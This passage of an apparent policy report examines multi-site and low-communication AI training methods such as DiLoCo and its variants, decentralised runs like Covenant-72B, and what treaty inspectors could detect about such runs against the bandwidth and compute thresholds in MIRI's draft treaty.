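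Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer large single campuses. Extra links cause more failures and complicate the software, and building across several states requires more permits. Separate sites become attractive when a single grid connection would take too long or the local utility won't commit to such a large customer. The study rejects using thousands of tiny sites, which would offer little advantage "except perhaps for concealing them", though that exception matters for inspections.

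The plan has not been tested at full scale, but Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. According to StorageReview's *WhiteFiber's Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster*, Nvidia reported that training ran at more than 96% of the speed perfect scaling would have given.

### What developers have disclosed

Google has trained models this way since at least 2023. *Gemini* (2023) describes training the largest version of that model across multiple data centers. Each replica of the model ran within one group of tightly connected chips, and the groups exchanged gradients. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same approach with groups of 8,960 newer chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97% of the time went into useful training for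 the first Gemini and 93% for Gemini 2.5. The later run was larger and had hardware failures several times an hour, so the drop isn't evidence that distance slowed it down.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that it was unclear how many data centers Google used to train the first Gemini, or how far apart they were. Epoch AI suspects that Gemini 2.5 was trained in two to four neighbouring buildings, perhaps all on one campus in Ohio. If they were all on one campus, an inspector with access to all of it could have visited the entire run in a day.

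OpenAI needed several clusters for GPT-4.5 because no single one had enough computing power, according to remarks by its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI hasn't said how far apart those clusters were. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* quotes an OpenAI paper on jobs that fill "multiple datacenters in the same grid", but data centers on the same grid can be far apart, since the main eastern grid of North America stretches from Florida into Canada.

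More recently, OpenAI has returned to training at a single site. It trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI called this its largest training run so far. Spreading a run across sites is therefore still optional at the frontier, and Epoch AI's guess that companies would prefer one big campus has held up.

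Companies are nevertheless building the networks. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* Light needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover that distance in fibre. Microsoft's dedicated AI network has 120,000 miles of fibre, some of it new and some repurposed. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes separate networks within racks, within sites and between sites, so that only traffic that can tolerate the delay has to travel far. Neither article names a model that Microsoft or OpenAI has trained across both sites.

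Meta's Prometheus cluster will draw a gigawatt and occupy several buildings in one region, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). An online summary of that paper gives the bandwidth between each pair of regions as 16 to 48 Pbit/s, well above the 6 Pbit/s in the 23-site plan. Scazzariello and colleagues mention that xAI is also extending its Colossus 2 cluster across several nearby sites.

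A much smaller company, the cloud provider WhiteFiber, joined two sites 83 km apart in 2026. Its supplier, DriveNets, reports a bandwidth of 136 Tbit/s each way, enough to carry the example model's gradients in 0.12 seconds. The round trip takes 0.9 milliseconds. DriveNets says this is within 8% of the physical limit, and the 5-microsecond rule gives the same margin. These are the vendors' figures, and they describe the link rather than the speed of a training run.

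A lockstep run can also continue when some of its chips fail. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes. If every chip has to stop and restart together, which takes ten minutes, only 44% of the time goes into training. In Meta's newer system, only the replica with the fault drops out. The others carry on, and when it returns it copies the current training state from them. In a test with about 98,000 chips, this raised productive time to 80%. The evidence that dropping replicas doesn't harm the model comes from experiments with only 256 chips. If inspectors sealed one site, the run would therefore slow down but needn't end.

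### What an outsider could see

A run on the scale of the 23-site plan would be hard to miss, because the builder would have to dig trenches across several states, obtain the permits and order hundreds of thousands of transceivers. Few organisations could pay for it. Dylan Patel, the founder of the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, told Transformer that Microsoft alone had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion. The plausible owners are the largest cloud and AI companies, governments and national telecom operators.

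The example model is a harder case. Its 1.6 Tbit/s would fit on a single wavelength of light. IEEE ComSoc's *AT&T sets 1.6 Tbps long distance speed record* (2025) reports that AT&T reached this rate in a trial on its own network. One pair of fibres can carry dozens of wavelengths. Deaton's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a dedicated link that carries 57.6 Tbit/s over 300 km on one pair, part of a planned network between five American data centers. Internet2, the research network operator that built it, does not name the customer. A developer who leases existing fibre doesn't have to dig, and there are more possible owners than the 10-gigawatt plan suggests.

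A fast link also doesn't prove that two sites are training one model, since cloud companies use such links for other purposes. Power use might offer another clue. Chips that pause together at every training step make a site's power use swing, and the swings at sites training in lockstep should coincide. But operators already smooth out these swings to protect the grid, so inspectors couldn't count on seeing them.

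Under the MIRI draft, the link alone would make two sites count as one cluster. The draft's threshold is 25 Gbit/s, and the example run needs 64 times that. If the sites synchronise at every step, with ten-second steps and 16-bit gradients, training any model with more than about 16 billion parameters would exceed the threshold.

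## Training methods that synchronise rarely

A lockstep run of the example model needs 1.6 Tbit/s between sites. Low-communication training removes most of that traffic. Each site trains its replica alone for H steps before the sites combine their results. The replicas drift apart during those steps, so the finished model differs from the one a single site would have produced. How much worse it is, if at all, depends on the number of sites, H and how heavily the sites compress what they send.

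### The DiLoCo algorithm

Most of these methods build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind published in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces the idea to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

Write θ for the shared parameters, θ1 to θk for the replicas at k sites, and v for a running total that starts at zero. One round of DiLoCo goes like this:

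```
1. copy      θi ← θ                       (at every site i)
2. train     H ordinary steps on θi       (each site on its own data)
3. compare   Δi = θ − θi
4. average   Δ = (Δ1 + … + Δk) / k
5. update    v ← 0.9 v + Δ
             θ ← θ − R (Δ + 0.9 v)
6. repeat from 1
```

Step 2 is normal training, usually with a version of Adam. The difference Δi, called the site's outer gradient, is the total change in its parameters over the round, with the sign reversed so that subtracting it moves θ towards the newly trained replicas. Only step 4 uses the links between sites. Step 5 is the outer optimizer. With R = 1 and no v, it would replace θ with the mean of the replicas. The running total v adds momentum, so the model moves further in directions that stay consistent from round to round.

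*DiLoCo* (2023) tried several outer optimizers and chose this one, with R = 0.7 and H = 500, for models of up to 400 million parameters. It also tried synchronising Adam's two running averages, but this tripled the data to send without significantly improving results. Each site therefore keeps its own averages and sends only one number per parameter.

Step 5 treats Δ as if it were a gradient. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) point out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so the evidence for the method is largely experimental.

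### Sending the updates in pieces

DiLoCo on its own cuts total traffic by a factor of H but still sends it in bursts. With the example model and H = 100, the sites exchange nothing for 1,000 seconds, and then each must send a trillion numbers while its chips wait. At 16 bits per number, a 16 Gbit/s link would need another 1,000 seconds, so the chips would be idle half the time. Keeping the wait to 5% of the training time would require a 320 Gbit/s link.

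*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) spreads out the bursts by dividing the model into fragments of three layers each and sending them in turn. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the first is sent at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between synchronisations. A model with 100 billion parameters and 108 layers has 36 fragments, so a small part of the model is sent about every two steps.

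The sites also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives, each site mixes it with its own, more recently trained version. In a test on a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, though the researchers advise no more than five. Five steps of the example run take 50 seconds, so distance matters even less than in lockstep training.

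Finally, they shortened each number to 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the rough size. The receiving site still adds the numbers in 32-bit arithmetic. They found no loss of quality from shortening the numbers, but setting some of them to zero made the model clearly worse.

They then simulated how much bandwidth a 100-billion-parameter model with 4.9-second steps would need to keep its chips computing 95% of the time. The low-communication rows all use H = 100.

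| Method | Bandwidth for 95% computing time |
|---|---|
| Lockstep | 391 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo | 49 Gbit/s |
| DiLoCo in fragments | 11 Gbit/s |
| The same, sending during training | 5.2 Gbit/s |
| The same, with 4-bit numbers | 1.1 Gbit/s |

Without the later improvements, synchronising a hundredth as often saves only a factor of eight.

In an actual training run, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.45 with both lockstep training and Streaming DiLoCo. Lockstep training exchanged 4,418 terabytes of data, and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. The researchers calculated that over a 1 Gbit/s link, lockstep training would have taken 1,097 hours and Streaming DiLoCo under 9. With unlimited bandwidth, either would have taken just under 7 hours.

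### Bandwidth for the example model

Once the traffic is spread evenly over the round, the bandwidth each site needs is:

```
bits per number × N ÷ (H × seconds per step)
```

At H = 100 and 4 bits, that is 4 × 10^12 ÷ 1,000, or 4 Gbit/s. This is 1/400 of the lockstep figure, because synchronising less often reduces it by a factor of 100 and using shorter numbers reduces it by a further factor of 4. The table gives the result for other values of H.

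| H | Time between synchronisations | 16-bit numbers | 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 minutes | 53 Gbit/s | 13 Gbit/s |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 16 Gbit/s | 4 Gbit/s |
| 300 | 50 minutes | 5.3 Gbit/s | 1.3 Gbit/s |
| 500 | 83 minutes | 3.2 Gbit/s | 0.8 Gbit/s |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 1.6 Gbit/s | 0.4 Gbit/s |

At 4 Gbit/s, the example run uses less than a sixth of the 25 Gbit/s threshold in MIRI's draft treaty.

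The total amount of data is still large because the sites send it continuously. Each site would send about 4,300 terabytes over the run's 864,000 steps, equivalent to one full checkpoint every eight hours.

Bigger models do not necessarily need faster links. In the simulation by Douillard and colleagues, keeping the chips computing 95% of the time required 2.0 Gbit/s for a model with one billion parameters, 1.4 for ten billion and 1.1 for a hundred billion. The larger models took longer over each step, which left more time for sending data. They also simulated DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, using a step time of about 20 seconds estimated from DeepSeek's report. Its chips could stay busy almost all the time on 4 Gbit/s, compared with about 1 Tbit/s for training in lockstep. An inspector who knows only how much data flows between two sites therefore learns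 little about the size of the model.

These methods do increase the memory each site needs. Besides its replica, a site has to keep the shared parameters from the last synchronisation and the running total v, which add 8 terabytes to the example model's 14. Ordinary computer memory can hold most of this extra data, since the AI chips need only one fragment of it at a time. The site still needs enough chips for a complete replica. *FoMoE* (2026) notes that earlier systems of this kind rely on full replicas and proposes a design for mixture-of-experts models that would avoid them. If such designs work for large models, smaller sites could take part.

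Other variants from 2026 try to work over slower links. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, by Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) at the startup Pluralis Research, lets each replica apply its own outer gradient immediately and start the next round while the parameters are averaged in the background. The replicas then start from slightly different parameters. Pairs of replicas can reduce these differences by also averaging their latest outer gradients, but they have to wait for this step to finish. The researchers tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with eight replicas, each on a single chip.

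According to their simulation, DiLoCo over 200 Mbit/s links would keep the chips busy 53% of the time, while the version with no waiting would keep them busy 100% of the time and cut training on a trillion tokens from 29 weeks to 16. After 30 billion tokens, the faster version had a slightly worse perplexity (a measure of prediction error that rises with the loss), at 15.9 compared with 15.5 for DiLoCo and 14.9 for lockstep training. The faster version sends data when the link would otherwise be idle, so a developer can use a slower link, but an observer could still measure the same volume of data.

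*AutoLoCo* (2026) reduces the volume of data sent by adjusting how often the replicas synchronise during training. In a fine-tuning test with eight replicas, it synchronised 49 times, compared with 65 for DiLoCo, and sent 24.6% less data. However, the model still scored 4.25 points lower on a test of following instructions than one trained in lockstep. SparseLoCo, a variant meant for ordinary internet connections, reduces the volume much more.

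### Sites that drop out and return

In Streaming DiLoCo, all sites must still follow the same schedule, so if one fails, the others wait. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which Google DeepMind and Google Research published in April 2026, removes that requirement. It divides the chips into independent learners, each with a complete copy of the model. A central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, holds the shared parameters and applies the outer optimizer.

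The team divided the model into 24 fragments of roughly equal size. Learners send one fragment at every step, so each fragment synchronises every 24 steps. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported their progress. The quorum was one in most of the experiments. The synchronizer then allows a short grace period for others to report, which fits into spare time and so causes no delay. It collects the fragment from every learner that has reported, averages the changes, applies the outer optimizer and sends the result to all connected learners, which keep training throughout.

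Learners that have processed more text get more weight in the average. A learner's weight is the number of tokens it has processed since its last update, multiplied by its tokens per step. A learner that processed twice as much text in the same number of steps therefore gets four times the weight, and an absent learner gets zero weight.

Simple averaging makes the model's updates too small because the outer gradients of different learners are almost at right angles to one another. The mean of M perpendicular vectors of equal length is shorter than each of them by a factor of √M, so with 16 learners the model would move only a quarter as far per round. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 learners, this raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 and on image benchmarks from 28.2 to 33.6.

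A learner that has been away briefly just resumes with its old parameters, and the normal cycle brings it up to date. After a long absence it has to do more:

1. It connects to the synchronizer and waits for the next fragment, which carries a time stamp.
2. It asks a healthy learner for a copy of its parameters and Adam averages. The healthy learner sends them once it has received the update with the same time stamp.
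3. While the copy is on its way, the returning learner stores all the new fragments that arrive.
4. It applies the stored fragments to the copy and starts training.

New learners join in the same way. This needs a fast link, because the copy is supposed to arrive within one cycle of H steps, after which the transfer starts to hold up the other learners. For the example model, the parameters and averages come to 12 terabytes in 32-bit numbers. At H = 100 they would have to arrive within 1,000 seconds, which takes 96 Gbit/s, or 24 times the run's normal traffic. Over a 4 Gbit/s link the copy would take 6.7 hours. As with Meta's lockstep system, losing a site would not end the run, but bringing one back after days away would be slow without a faster link.

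The team tested the design by simulating failures in 1.2 million chips. Each chip failed once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, the chips still spent 88% of their time on useful training. The figure was 58% for conventional training that can drop the faulty group of chips and continue with the rest, known as elastic training, and 27% for conventional training without that ability. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares the 88% with the 27%, but 58% is the better comparison for a developer with modern software. At 150,000 simulated chips, which is closer to today's largest runs, the three figures are 98%, 88% and 72%, respectively.

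The much-quoted bandwidth comparison also comes from a simulation. It covers a model with five billion parameters, trained across eight data centers with one-second steps. To spend 95% of the time computing, lockstep training needs 198 Gbit/s, and Decoupled DiLoCo needs 0.84 Gbit/s with 4-bit numbers. With five-second steps, these requirements fall to 40 Gbit/s and 0.17 Gbit/s.

Google has also tested the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States: three in the West, two in the South, two on the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. The learners communicated over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which Douillard describes as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centers. Training went about as fast as with all eight learners in one data center. Lockstep training over the same links was at least ten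 to twenty times slower, but the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because anyone planning a large lockstep run would reserve more bandwidth.

The published results for the 12-billion-parameter run concern its speed. The evidence on quality comes from versions of Google's Gemma 4 models, which averaged 64.1% on benchmarks when trained with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% when trained conventionally. At nine billion parameters, the largest size compared, Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 68.0% on text and 55.3% on images, while conventional training averaged 67.8% and 56.2%. Describing these results as "matching" is fair for text but slightly generous for images, where Decoupled DiLoCo scored one or two points lower at all three sizes tested.

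Learners also don't need the same hardware. The team combined two generations of Google's chips in one run, and the slowest learners trailed the fastest by 18% even before artificial delays were added. When every learner waited for all the others, the image score was 37.6. With a quorum of one and no grace period, the synchronizer often merged a single learner's work at a time, and the score fell to 25.7. Adding the grace period brought the score back up to 37.0 without making any chips wait.

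In another experiment, the team started with four learners and added up to twelve more whenever spare chips were available. The run finished in 62% of the original time, and the model's benchmark scores were about the same. An agreement that assumes a fixed list of participating sites would be poorly suited to such a run.

The system can also record which learners contributed to each update and when, so the team can repeat a run bit for bit despite the unpredictable timing. A developer could use such a log to prove what a declared multi-site run had done, and re-running a sample of the work would be much harder without one.

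### The cost in quality

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic comparison with conventional training. They trained models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas, tuning the settings each time. They then used the results to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. All the runs in the table used H = 30 and about 20 tokens per parameter. The percentages show how much higher or lower the loss was than with conventional training.

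| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | – |

More replicas make the result worse, though the effect is smaller for larger models. In the paper's fit for conventional training, the loss is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the model's size, so a model would have to be about 3% larger to make up the 0.29% difference. Since the amount of training text grows with the model, that means about 6% more computation, which is a small increase for a developer who can't get enough chips or power in one place.

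However, Charles and colleagues also ran DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, and it beat conventional training at every model size. Part of DiLoCo's good results therefore comes from the outer optimizer, which a developer with one site could also use. At 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo with four replicas did 0.5% worse than with one.

The trend with size is also less certain than it looks. The paper fits a separate curve for each number of replicas, and these curves predict that four replicas should match conventional training at about 4 billion parameters and beat it at 10 billion. In the runs themselves, four replicas did worse than conventional training at both sizes, and the gap was wider at 10 billion. The example model is a hundred times larger than that, so the curves are not a reliable guide to whether it would lose or gain from being trained at eight sites.

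The penalty for synchronising rarely seems to shrink with longer training. When Douillard and colleagues went from two replicas to four with their billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 2.66 to 2.73 after 25 billion tokens but only from 2.45 to 2.47 after 250 billion. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a similar pattern for a model with two billion parameters and eight learners. The model did slightly worse than a conventionally trained one after 26 billion tokens and slightly better after 1.3 trillion. Developers now usually train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so the short runs in the table may overstate the penalty.

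Studies disagree about whether larger models tolerate a higher H. Charles and colleagues found that the loss rises slowly as H increases from 5 to 300, and more slowly for larger models, which suggests that very large ones could synchronise quite rarely. But Koneputugodage and colleagues found that increasing H to 1,000 barely affected their model with 160 million parameters and clearly harmed those with 600 million and 1.5 billion. For the largest, perplexity after ten billion tokens was 17.5 in lockstep, 18.7 at H = 100, 22.7 at H = 500 and 28.2 at H = 1,000.

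The set-ups may explain the difference. Charles and colleagues chose a new outer step size (R in the formulas) for each H and found that the best value rises with H. The Pluralis team kept the 2023 value throughout. Its run was also short, at about 19,000 steps, so at H = 1,000 the replicas synchronised only 19 times, compared with 864 times in the example run. On this evidence, H = 100 is a reasonable assumption for a competent developer, and the last two rows of the bandwidth table are much more speculative.

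The Decoupled DiLoCo team reports that in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), a version of DiLoCo produced a worse model than conventional training did, though the team's own models held up well after further fine-tuning. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* starts from the view that communicating less makes the replicas combine less well. A capable laboratory can apparently keep this effect small, but it takes careful tuning.

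### How few bits are enough

Besides raising H, a developer can lower the bandwidth needed by sending fewer bits per number. At H = 100, the example run needs 1 Gbit/s for each bit sent per number. Decoupled DiLoCo tested this on a model with two billion parameters under heavy simulated failures. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss by only 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32% and 1 bit by 83%, which ruined the model. The paper suggests that more advanced compression might do better.

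Engineers design long-distance fibre links to deliver practically every bit correctly 99.999% of the time. In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) asked how much of that reliability training needs, and simulated four sites that send their updates to a hub over 1,000 km of fibre. Each block of 32 numbers in an update shares one 8-bit scale, which adds a quarter of a bit per number.

On a toy problem, in which a network with 22,000 parameters was trained until it stopped improving, using 5 bits per number raised the loss by 0.4% and using 4 bits raised it by 1.8%. Reddy takes 5 bits as the requirement there. A language model with 70 million parameters worked with 1 bit per number, but only over the first 340 rounds of training, when it was still far from finished. The 1-bit run did slightly better than the one with a perfect link because the 1-bit code shrank every update by about a third,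 which happened to suit the training settings. Shrinking the updates by the same amount on the perfect link helped just as much.

Reddy concludes that the need is between 1 and 5 bits and that these experiments can't narrow the range further. For the example run, that is 1 to 5 Gbit/s. The 4-bit figure has much stronger support than any lower figure because it comes from experiments on language models with billions of parameters.

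Small errors can also build up if the hub keeps an exact copy of the model while the sites apply rounded updates, because the copies slowly diverge. On the toy problem, the 4-bit penalty grew from 1.8% after 40 rounds to 86% after 640. The penalty disappears if the hub applies the same rounded update as the sites, which adds no overhead.

The study also measured what happens when a site's update fails to arrive. On the toy problem, missing 2% of the rounds made no clear difference, and missing 10% raised the loss by about 2 to 4%. When each site missed 20 to 25% of the rounds, the loss rose by 7% if the outages were short and 16% if they were long. The language model was less sensitive. Missing 20% of the rounds early in its training raised the loss by about 2%, whether the outages lasted one round or eight.

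## Training over ordinary internet links

Google tested Decoupled DiLoCo between its own data centers. Other groups have trained models over the public internet, using slower links and often chips owned by strangers.

An early example is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s in 14 groups of eight. The groups ran DiLoCo, synchronising every 100 steps and sending 8-bit numbers. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that they computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 8.3 minutes synchronising, so the chips were computing 82% of the time. The model was weak, scoring 32.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gets 25%.

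### Covenant-72B

Lidin and colleagues describe a much larger run by the startup Covenant AI, which announced the result in March 2026. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each participant, or peer, held a full copy of the model on at least eight Nvidia B200 chips.

The peers used a variant of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo. Each one trains alone for 30 steps and works out its outer gradient Δi. It also keeps a store of unsent changes, ei, which starts at zero. A round then finishes like this:

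```
1. add        c = Δi + 0.95 ei
2. select     keep the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in c
3. quantize   shorten each kept number to 2 bits, giving si
4. store      ei ← c − si
5. update     θ ← θ − (mean of all the peers' si)
```

Step 2 holds back more than 98% of the numbers. For step 3, *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes dividing the range of values into four equal bands and replacing each number with the average of the numbers in its band. Each number then needs only two bits to identify its band, and a short table lists the four averages.

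Step 4, known as error feedback, corrects for what the other steps lose. Suppose a parameter changes by the same small amount every round, and that amount is never among the 64 largest changes. Its unsent total climbs towards 20 times that amount, so the total will probably be large enough to be selected eventually. Without the store of unsent changes, the other peers might never receive the change.

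Each number sent takes 14 bits, 2 for the value and 12 for its position in the block. Because only one parameter in 64 is sent, the average is 0.22 bits per parameter, 146 times less than sending every parameter in 32 bits. Covenant-72B is therefore good evidence that better compression can go below the 1 bit per parameter that ruined Decoupled DiLoCo's test model.

An average of 16.9 peers, and at most 20, contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part at some point. Because anyone could join, a scoring system called Gauntlet tested updates on small samples of text and selected which updates to include. Peers received payment through Bittensor, a blockchain network. They exchanged updates through a commercial storage service, so they didn't need direct connections to one another.

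BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections, but few homes have eight B200s. Renting eight costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. Eight B200s amount to roughly 18 H100-equivalents, slightly over the 16 at which MIRI's draft treaty requires registration.

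In each round, the peers computed for 20 minutes and then communicated for an average of 70 seconds, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues report link speeds of at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads.

These figures don't fit together. With the stated compression, one update is 15.75 gigabits, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mbit/s. Downloading updates from 19 other peers takes another ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. The 70 seconds would be much closer to right if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the links eight times faster. At the printed speeds, the chips would have been busy about 62% of the time. The training run would still be workable, but the 94.5% figure doesn't prove what a 110 Mbit/s uplink can do.

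With this compression, each update from the trillion-parameter example model would be about 27 gigabytes. If eight sites synchronised every 30 steps, each would send 0.7 Gbit/s and receive 5.1 Gbit/s. If they synchronised every 100 steps, these figures would fall to 0.2 and 1.5 Gbit/s. Each site receives more than it sends because it downloads every other site's update separately, so this design suits a few large sites better than hundreds of small ones.

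Lidin and colleagues compared the model with two others of similar size trained in ordinary clusters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before any fine-tuning.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 (65B) | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
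| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. After fine-tuning, it did better than both at following instructions but worse than K2 at grade-school mathematics, scoring 63.9% to K2's 79.0%.

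The baselines are old, however. Meta released LLaMA 2 in 2023, and K2 followed in 2024. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as the kind of model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024. Covenant-72B was also trained on better text than LLaMA 2, including a large filtered web collection from 2024 and a final phase of higher-quality material. Better data can hide a loss in performance caused by poor communication between machines. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled, and nobody has trained the same model on the same data in one place.

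Fewer peers took part in the run than the schedule assumed, so the team held the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant for 13,500 steps to allow for a longer run. Later, when the loss stopped improving, they cut the size of the outer update by about a third. A developer with guaranteed chips would have avoided at least the scheduling problem.

### Other long-distance runs

Covenant-72B's peers each needed enough memory for a whole replica of the model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement with pipeline parallelism, which divides the model's layers into stages and spreads them across the participants. Their startup, Pluralis Research, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The 330 contributing machines were mostly consumer graphics cards, and none held more than one of the seven stages. The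 software compressed the results sent between stages about a hundredfold and averaged copies of the same stage in the background.

Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. For a given amount of computing capacity, the system processed 63% as many tokens as a conventional H100 cluster, and the final loss was close to that of a centralised reference run. In separate tests on a one-billion-parameter model, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging. The run still depended on a single Pluralis service to admit new machines and assign them to stages. It used only about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and at that pace it would take more than four years to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24.

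Orion-100B is larger only in its number of parameters. Cruz reports that Macrocosmos, another company on the Bittensor network, split the 100-billion-parameter model into 16 stages and ran three copies of it on 48 single A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The median connection was 856 Mbit/s up and 1,322 Mbit/s down, and training ran about 65% as fast as it would have on machines in one place. All five data centers were in the United States, although Cruz calls the infrastructure globally distributed.

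Macrocosmos stopped training Orion-100B after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. A model that size would normally need at least two trillion tokens, which would take seven years at the reported 9,000 tokens per second. The test shows that the training system works, but provides almost no evidence about the quality of a finished model. The same is true of a 176-billion-parameter demonstration on four internet-connected machines, which Victor mentions in *Bittensor This Week* without saying how long it trained.

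Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, and volunteers restarted its training network from the public code. BlockEden.xyz reported that the volunteers planned a trillion-parameter run for May. No finished model seems to have resulted, but the restart suggests that dealing with the organiser may not be enough to end a decentralised run.

Fewer, larger sites are closer to what a state would use. Suppose two sites 9,000 miles apart train a 32-billion-parameter model over a 25 Gbit/s link, the threshold speed in MIRI's draft. Light takes about 72 milliseconds to cover that distance in fibre, but sending a full set of 16-bit gradients would take 20 seconds. That would badly slow most lockstep runs, so the sites would have to synchronise rarely or compress what they send.

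*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a small model across three supercomputers with different hardware and separate job queues. Communication took up only 6% of the time at H = 1,000. Sites dropped out four times, and each time the system reassigned their unfinished work without losing any data or training on it twice. But perplexity was worse, at 34.7 compared with 28.2 for training in one place. The run lasted 20,000 steps, so the sites synchronised only about 20 times, much as in the Pluralis experiments that also did badly at H = 1,000. The paper describes the method's value as operational rather than competitive, because it lets researchers combine scattered allocations of computer time into one run.

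### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also suits slow links, because the sites that produce answers only receive new parameters and return text. The text is tiny by comparison, at 4 gigabytes for a billion tokens of 4 bytes each.

The answering sites don't need the latest parameters either. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that they can keep working with a version two to five steps old while the next one arrives. The link must still be fast enough to keep up on average, but the sites don't have to wait for each transfer.

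Suppose the training site sends out one terabyte of parameters every 30 minutes, enough for a trillion parameters at 8 bits each:

```
8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 1,800 seconds = 4.4 × 10^9 bits per second = 4.4 Gbit/s
```

In practice it can send much less. Reinforcement learning changes the parameters so little at each step that most of them stay the same when rounded to 16 bits. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* quotes a measurement by the cloud company Fireworks AI in which more than 98% were identical from one checkpoint to the next. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* gives a full checkpoint size of about 1.1 terabytes and an average change of 22 gigabytes. Sending that change every half hour needs about 0.1 Gbit/s. Fireworks AI also sends a full copy from time to time, which brings the average to roughly 0.3 Gbit/s.

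Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used this approach in 2026 for a commercial model built from Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how clusters generating answers in the United States and Europe received new parameters after every training step. Each set of changes compressed to a few gigabytes and travelled through ordinary cloud storage.

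In reinforcement learning, the sites that generate answers can account for most of the computation. In INTELLECT-2, a Prime Intellect training run described by Epoch AI, more than 800 machines generated answers for training a 32-billion-parameter model. They used four times as much computation as the machines that did the training, partly because the system discarded answers that taught the model nothing. An inspector who counted operations only at the training site would have missed about four-fifths of the total. But there was still a training site to find, and this kind of reinforcement learning starts from a model already trained in the usual way.

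### The gap to the largest runs

The table compares these runs by total FLOP, using six operations per parameter per token, and adds two others for scale. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes one of them, an openly documented run that a team of about ten people began in August 2026 and that was due to last three months. Each token passes through only 23 billion of the model's 535 billion parameters. The other, xAI's Grok 4, is the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI.

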